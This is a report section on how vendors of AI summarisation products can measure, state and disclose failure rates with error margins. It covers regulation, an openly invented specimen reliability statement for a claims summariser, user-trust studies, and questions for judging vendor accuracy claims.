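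### Which rules give companies a reason to publish

| Instrument | Is a rate required? | Is an error margin required? | Is it public? | Does anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No | Partly, through the EU database | Mostly the provider; authorities can investigate |
| US model cards for health software | Performance information, until the repeal takes effect | No | No, software users only | Certification bodies |
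| FDA draft guidance on AI devices | Recommended | No general rule | A public summary is recommended | FDA, when it reviews a device |
| NIST and Canadian guidance | Recommended when reporting a test | Recommended | Encouraged, except for sensitive details | No |
| Terms of service and uptime guarantees | Only for uptime | No | Usually | Customers can check uptime |
| Outcome pricing | A count of paid results | No | No | The customer, imperfectly |
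| Warranties and AI insurance | If the parties agree | If the parties agree | Rarely | The buyer, the insurer or an auditor |

The EU AI Act changes the incentives most for the products it covers, because their providers must test and declare accuracy. Customers who can compare the declared figures will also ask harder questions about the worst one. Much of this effect depends on standards that are still missing, since the figures won't be comparable if providers define accuracy differently.

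For products outside the Act, including the invented one, contracts are more promising than guidance because a warranty or a lower insurance premium rewards a vendor for measuring well, while companies are free to ignore NIST's advice. The guidance is still useful to a buyer drafting a tender, and to a vendor that may have to show a regulator such as the FTC "competent and reliable evidence" for an accuracy claim. But the numbers produced under contracts are mostly private, so they do little to help small buyers or claimants.

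### Cost, false precision and gaming

Mandatory disclosure could hurt small firms, which have fewer experts to spare for testing. ONC made a similar argument about burden, and *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports large savings, although the $1.55 billion covers the whole rule, not just the model cards. A sensible law could keep costs down by requiring an interval without setting a minimum sample size. A start-up could check 100 summaries in about eight hours and, if it found five failures, publish a failure rate of 5% with an interval from 2.2% to 11.2%. Customers who need more certainty could pay for a larger test. The Canadian institute likewise wants disclosure to be proportionate to a system's risk and potential impact.

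A reasonable criticism of the EU's approach is that a declared percentage can also look more certain than it is. A customer who reads only "95% accurate" in an instruction manual can't tell whether the test covered 40 summaries or 40,000. Adding the margin of error and the test date is a better remedy than removing the number, which would leave customers with even less information.

Companies may game any figure the law makes them publish, by choosing an easy metric or tuning the product to a known test. The Canadian institute acknowledges that overly rigid reporting rules could encourage this, and suggests that independent bodies keep part of each test secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a similar approach, in which NIST tests AI models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with large models that handle both images and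 text. Even without such a programme for finished products, a buyer of claims software can test them on its own recent files, which no vendor has seen.

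## Writing and judging a reliability statement

The EU AI Act will require some vendors to declare an accuracy figure, but it provides no template for explaining how they measured it. A vendor that wants customers to be able to rely on its figure can publish a reliability statement of about a page.

### What to include

- Product and version: a failure rate applies to one combination of model, prompt and other software. McKinney and colleagues recommend testing a locked version of a model instead of one that its provider keeps updating.
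- Intended use: a product can do one job well and a similar one badly. As Lomond (2026), in *After the Rush to Build*, points out, "summarize the file" can mean a chronology, an overview, notes or a list of facts to flag.
- Definition and unit of failure: two vendors can both report 5% when one counts summaries and the other counts facts. The definition also needs a rule for blank or unusable outputs, which Madeyski and colleagues ask researchers to count separately.
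- Severity classes: without them, a reader can't tell spelling mistakes from wrong payments.
- Sample and dates: readers need these to judge whether the tested work resembles their own.
- Graders and their error: people disagree, and LLM judges can be biased in one direction. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which proposes a reporting standard for LLM judges, asks for the size and direction of that bias. If developers tuned the judge, it also asks them to confirm the result on data they hadn't used for tuning.
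- Failure rates with error margins: the statement should give the counts, the confidence level and the method.
- Consistency over repeated runs: this shows whether running a task again is a useful check.
- Known weak conditions: users can check those cases more carefully.
- Comparison with the previous method or with people: a 5% failure rate is an improvement if people fail 8% of the time and a step backwards if they fail 2% of the time.
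- Human checking: the people affected by the work need the residual failure rate, and the raw rate alone doesn't provide it.
- Expiry date and retest rule: Lomond reports that new frontier models now arrive within weeks of each other, where they used to come every six months. SiftMed, which sponsored the article, sells software that spares insurers the retesting, so it has a reason to stress this burden.
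- Who paid for the test and who verified it: a vendor that tests its own product can choose a favourable definition or sample.

### A specimen for the claims product

This statement is for the invented product that summarises insurance claims. The version number, dates and grading disagreements are invented too.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Product | Claims Summariser 3.2, released 3 August 2026. We have not changed the model, prompt or scanning software since then. |
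| Intended use | Summaries of motor and storm claims, for trained handlers who also have the claim file. We have not tested flood claims. Do not use the summaries to settle claims automatically. |
| Failure | A summary fails if it contradicts the file or the policy in force on the date of loss, omits an item on our published list, or cites a page that doesn't support it. A file that produces no summary also counts as a failure. |
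| Severe failure | A failure that would change whether or how much the insurer pays if the handler relied on the summary. |
| Sample | 400 files from September 2026, drawn at random, ten from each of 40 insurers. 300 were motor claims and 100 were storm claims. |
| Graders | Two experienced handlers graded each summary separately. They disagreed on 14, and a third handler decided those. All of them may have missed some errors. |
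| Failure rates | All failures: 20 of 400, or 5% (95% interval 2.5% to 9.9%). Severe failures: 2 of 400, or 0.5% (about 0.1% to 3.5%). These are Wilson intervals, widened because failures cluster by insurer. |
| Consistency | We ran the 20 failed files again. Twelve failed again and eight succeeded. |
| Weak conditions | Storm claims: 11% failed (about 6% to 20%). Motor claims: 3% failed (about 1% to 8%). |
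| Comparison | None. We have not graded summaries that people wrote. |
| Human checking | Handlers at one insurer caught 14 of 20 planted errors. At that rate, 1.5% of summaries would still be wrong after review. The interval is 0.7% to 2.6% from the catch rate alone, and about 0.5% to 3.6% overall. |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027. We will retest sooner if we change the model, prompt, retrieval or scanning software, add a type of claim, or see signs of more failures. |
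| Payment and verification | We paid for the test and the graders. Nobody outside the company has verified it. Customers may repeat it on their own files and publish the results. |

The intervals for storm and motor claims are based on the same within-insurer correlation as the overall rate, 0.2, and on the assumption that every insurer sent the same mix of claims. The overall residual range combines the uncertainty in the handlers' catch rate with the widened interval for the raw failure rate. Another insurer's handlers might catch far more or far fewer errors, so each customer should run its own planted-error test.

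The vendor in this specimen discloses that it has not compared the product with people and that nobody independent has checked the work. The comparison would take about 33 hours of expert time, since experts would have to grade 400 summaries written by people, without knowing who or what had produced them. An insurer could do the independent check by testing the product on its own files. A vendor that left out these two rows would look more reliable than one that wrote "none", so buyers have good reason to insist on the full list.

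### One sentence for users

Few handlers will read a full page, so the vendor could replace the usual "can make mistakes" warning with this:

"About 1 in 20 of these summaries contains a mistake, or 1 in 9 for storm claims, so check the payout limit and exclusions against the file."

This keeps the failure rate and the main weak condition, and it directs handlers to the two items that caused severe failures in the test. It leaves out the error margin, so a handler can't tell that the true rate could be anywhere from 1 in 40 to 1 in 10. It also doesn't show that only two of the 20 failures were severe, how many errors remain after review, or who did the testing.

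The missing date could do the most damage, because the sentence may stay on the screen long after the product has changed. The vendor can prevent this by linking to the full statement and setting the software to remove the sentence when the statement expires.

The warning would also be more useful next to a tool for checking claims. Lefkowitz suggests that chatbots put a checkbox beside every claim, with space for notes on how the user checked it. A handler could fill in boxes for just the payout limit and the exclusions in a few seconds.

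### Formats that already exist

Model cards are the most widely adopted reporting format for AI models, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed them in 2019 as short documents that accompany a trained model and cover its version, intended uses and performance for different groups of people, with confidence intervals where possible. Because model cards describe a model and not a finished product, they have no set place for an expiry date, consistency over repeated runs or failures that remain after human checking.

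Current system cards are much longer, but only a few cover a product rather than a model. They also often leave out how the developer ran its tests. McCaslin and colleagues describe reports that put a model "above human average" without defining the people in the comparison. When testing its o3 model, OpenAI changed a published multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols to open-ended questions. That made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders can't interpret the scores unless the developer documents such changes.

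Error bars in developers' reports can be hard to interpret. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo quotes an Anthropic caption: "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems." The caption gives the method but no confidence level, so readers don't know how wide a 95% interval would be. By contrast, the evaluation group METR labels the 95% intervals in its chart of the length of tasks AI models can complete.

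McCaslin and colleagues' own standard, STREAM, is the closest of these formats to a full reliability statement. They developed it with advice from 23 experts, for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It asks for:

- the exact model version and the number of test items
- who graded the answers and how far the graders agreed, or how an automated grader compared with people
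- measures of uncertainty and the number of runs
- human results for comparison, or an explanation of why there are none
- what evidence would show that the developer's conclusion was wrong

A developer that can't publish sensitive details can show them to an independent body and publish that body's statement. The claims vendor could do the same with test files that contain claimants' personal information.

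STREAM has no items for severity classes, sampling from real use, errors left after human review, an expiry date or who paid. Most of these omissions make sense for its purpose, because a weapons test isn't supposed to be a random sample of what customers ask. STREAM also covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could meet every requirement and still have run a poor test.

Medical journals often require a reporting checklist. McKinney and colleagues mention TRIPOD-LLM, for studies of language models in healthcare, and FLAIR, for radiology. Both are meant for articles about a finished study, so a vendor would still have to add an expiry date and a rule for retesting. PRISMA-LLM, the checklist for systematic reviews, has the most useful questions about human checking, but it covers one author's use of a tool, not the tool's general failure rate.

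A vendor could therefore take the testing items from STREAM and the checking items from PRISMA-LLM, then add severity, expiry and payment. It shouldn't rely on an LLM to confirm that the result is complete. In *Coding-Free and Privacy-Preserving Agentic Framework for Data-Driven Clinical Research* (2026), Claude Sonnet and a human evaluator scored three reports against the same 28-item checklist. The model's scores averaged 96%, and the human's averaged 82%. For example, the model accepted code that was "available upon request", while the human required a public copy. Three reports are too few to estimate how often LLMs are more lenient than humans, but a lenient checker could pass an incomplete statement.

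### Whether a stated accuracy changes what people do

People respond to a model's stated accuracy even when nothing else differs. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) describes an experiment in which 1,994 online participants predicted whether people at a speed-dating event would want to see their dates again. After each prediction, participants saw a model's answer and could change their own. Everyone saw the same model answers, but some participants received no information about the model's accuracy, while others read that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%.

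Participants who read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than the rest. A figure of 60% or 70% made little difference compared with no figure. Halfway through, participants learned that the model had been right on 80% of the tasks so far. Stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer before this feedback, and 1.4% after it.

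Yin and colleagues then varied the model's actual performance in a second experiment with 757 people. When participants learned that the model had been right only 55% of the time, a stated accuracy of 90% rather than 60% no longer made a detectable difference. The stated accuracy still mattered when the model had been right every time.

These results suggest that a vendor can gain trust by stating a high number, until customers see how the product performs. A claims handler may never get that feedback, because nobody tells the handler which errors went unnoticed. An inflated claim could therefore influence handlers for much longer than it did the people in the experiment. However, the experiment was about speed dating, which is very different from insurance, and its bonus of ten cents per correct answer is a weak test of whether people behave differently when more is at stake.

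Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found that a model's stated and observed accuracy generally affected people's willingness to follow it more than the confidence it attached to each answer. A vendor is therefore unlikely to undo the effect of a misleading headline accuracy figure by printing "95% confident" beside each summary.

Knowing a system's accuracy doesn't necessarily help people decide when to trust it. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023), 281 participants did a loan prediction task with advice from a system that was 75% accurate. Some also read analogies that explained what the figure meant. The analogies did not help people follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. A follow-up with 248 people, who each saw analogies from several fields, gave the same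 result.

The researchers suspect that participants relied on the system too little because they overestimated their own ability. If so, the statement should include a comparison with people for users as well as buyers, because a handler who knows only the product's failure rate has nothing to compare it with. Neither experiment tested such a comparison, so this is still a guess, though a reasonable one.

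### How people read error margins

None of these accuracy experiments showed people an error margin. Other studies did, and even trained readers had trouble interpreting it. *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 120 researchers and 442 students in psychology. Respondents judged six statements about a confidence interval, all of which the paper treats as wrong. The researchers accepted more than three of the six on average, and did not clearly do better than students who had never taken a statistics course.

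The survey probably overstates the problem. Hoekstra, Morey and Wagenmakers (2018) acknowledge Miller and Ulrich's argument that some of the six statements could be correct. A buyer can also misunderstand the formal definition and still make a sensible decision. For example, someone who wrongly believes that the true rate has a 95% chance of being between 2.5% and 9.9% will plan for a rate above 5%.

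Readers treat the end of an interval as a sharp cutoff. If a buyer won't accept a failure rate above 10%, they may accept a product whose interval has an upper end of 9.9% and reject one whose interval has an upper end of 10.1%, even though the evidence for the two is almost the same.

*Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?* (Helske, Helske and colleagues, 2020) measured this effect in 113 researchers who used statistics. Participants saw results from made-up drug trials and used a slider to rate their confidence, from zero to full, that the drug had an effect. The study compared their answers on either side of p = 0.05, the usual cutoff for "statistical significance", where a 95% interval just touches zero.

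| How participants saw the result | Estimated drop in confidence at the cutoff (0 to 1 scale) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary error bar | 0.29 |
| Gradient plot, which fades beyond the 95% interval | 0.15 |
| Violin plot, which also narrows away from the estimate | 0.15 |

Text that gave the p-value and the interval came between the error bar and the other plots. Participants with expertise in statistics or machine learning had the largest drops.

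A second experiment weakens the case for gradients. In it, 37 researchers compared two groups, as a buyer would compare two products. The drop was small for every type of chart and differed little between them. The experiment had too few participants to show whether the drop really disappears in comparisons. Many participants in both experiments probably already knew the dangers of rigid cutoffs, so the drop may be larger among ordinary readers.

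Arawjo proposes the "smudge plot", a version of the gradient for AI test results. For the claims product, it would have a solid band from 2.5% to 9.9%. The colour would fade to 20% strength at the ends of the 99% interval, 2.0% and 12.0%, and almost vanish at the ends of the 99.9% interval, 1.6% and 14.8%. The smudge plot is a sensible choice for a chart, but the printed numbers should stay beside it because readers can't read an exact limit from a fading edge.

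*Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) reviews research suggesting that readers who don't understand a display of uncertainty may ignore it and judge by the average alone. The vendor can make that less likely by expressing the interval as a number of failures the buyer has to plan for: "In 1,000 summaries, expect about 50 failures, but plan for up to 99." No study described here tested that wording, so the vendor should try it on a few handlers and ask what they would do differently.

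### Six questions about someone else's claim

A reader can judge most reliability claims by asking for:

1. The denominator: the percentage of what, and how many were there?
2. The definition: what counted as a failure?
3. The sample: who chose the cases, and from what work?
4. The interval: how far could chance have moved the result?
5. The version: which product did the vendor test, and when?
6. The verifier: who checked the result, and who paid them?

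Compex Legal's *AI-powered medical record summarization*, an undated product page, advertises a product that resembles the invented one. The product, Asabell, summarises medical records for insurers and law firms. The page claims "accuracy rates of 98% or higher" but answers none of the six questions.

| Missing answer | Why it matters for the 98% |
|---|---|
| Denominator | If 98% of facts are right and a summary contains 20 independent facts, about a third of summaries contain an error. |
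| Definition | A summary that leaves out an old injury might still count as accurate. |
| Sample | Typed hospital letters are probably easier to summarise than handwritten notes. |
| Interval | One failure in 50 gives 98% accuracy, with a failure rate anywhere from 0.4% to 10.5%. With 100 failures in 5,000, the range is 1.6% to 2.4%. |
| Version | A buyer can't tell whether the figure applies to the current product. |
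| Verifier | Nobody outside the company is named as having checked it. |

The page also says that the summaries "ensure no details are missed". That is a claim of zero omissions, which no sample could prove.

The 98% figure may still be correct. Companies rarely put test methods in advertising, and Compex Legal may give them to customers who ask. But a buyer can't use the figure to decide how much checking to do, or to compare Asabell with a product that publishes a 5% failure rate per summary.

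Some buying advice for insurers wouldn't reveal how often a product fails. Claims Journal's *AI Medical Record Review* (2026) defines a "defensible" product by three requirements: page-level citations, human checks on every output, and an agreement that meets US rules on health privacy. Citations make errors easier to find, and human checks can remove some of them, but a product that failed on a fifth of its summaries could still meet all three.

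If a vendor can't answer the six questions, the buyer can run a small test. Suppose the vendor confirms that 98% means 98% of summaries. The buyer picks 100 of its own recent files at random and has experts check the summaries, which takes about eight hours. If the claim is true for those files and failures are independent, six or more failures would occur less than 2% of the time, so finding that many would be a strong reason to doubt the claim. Five or fewer failures would not confirm it, because a product with a 5% failure rate would do that well about 62% of the time.
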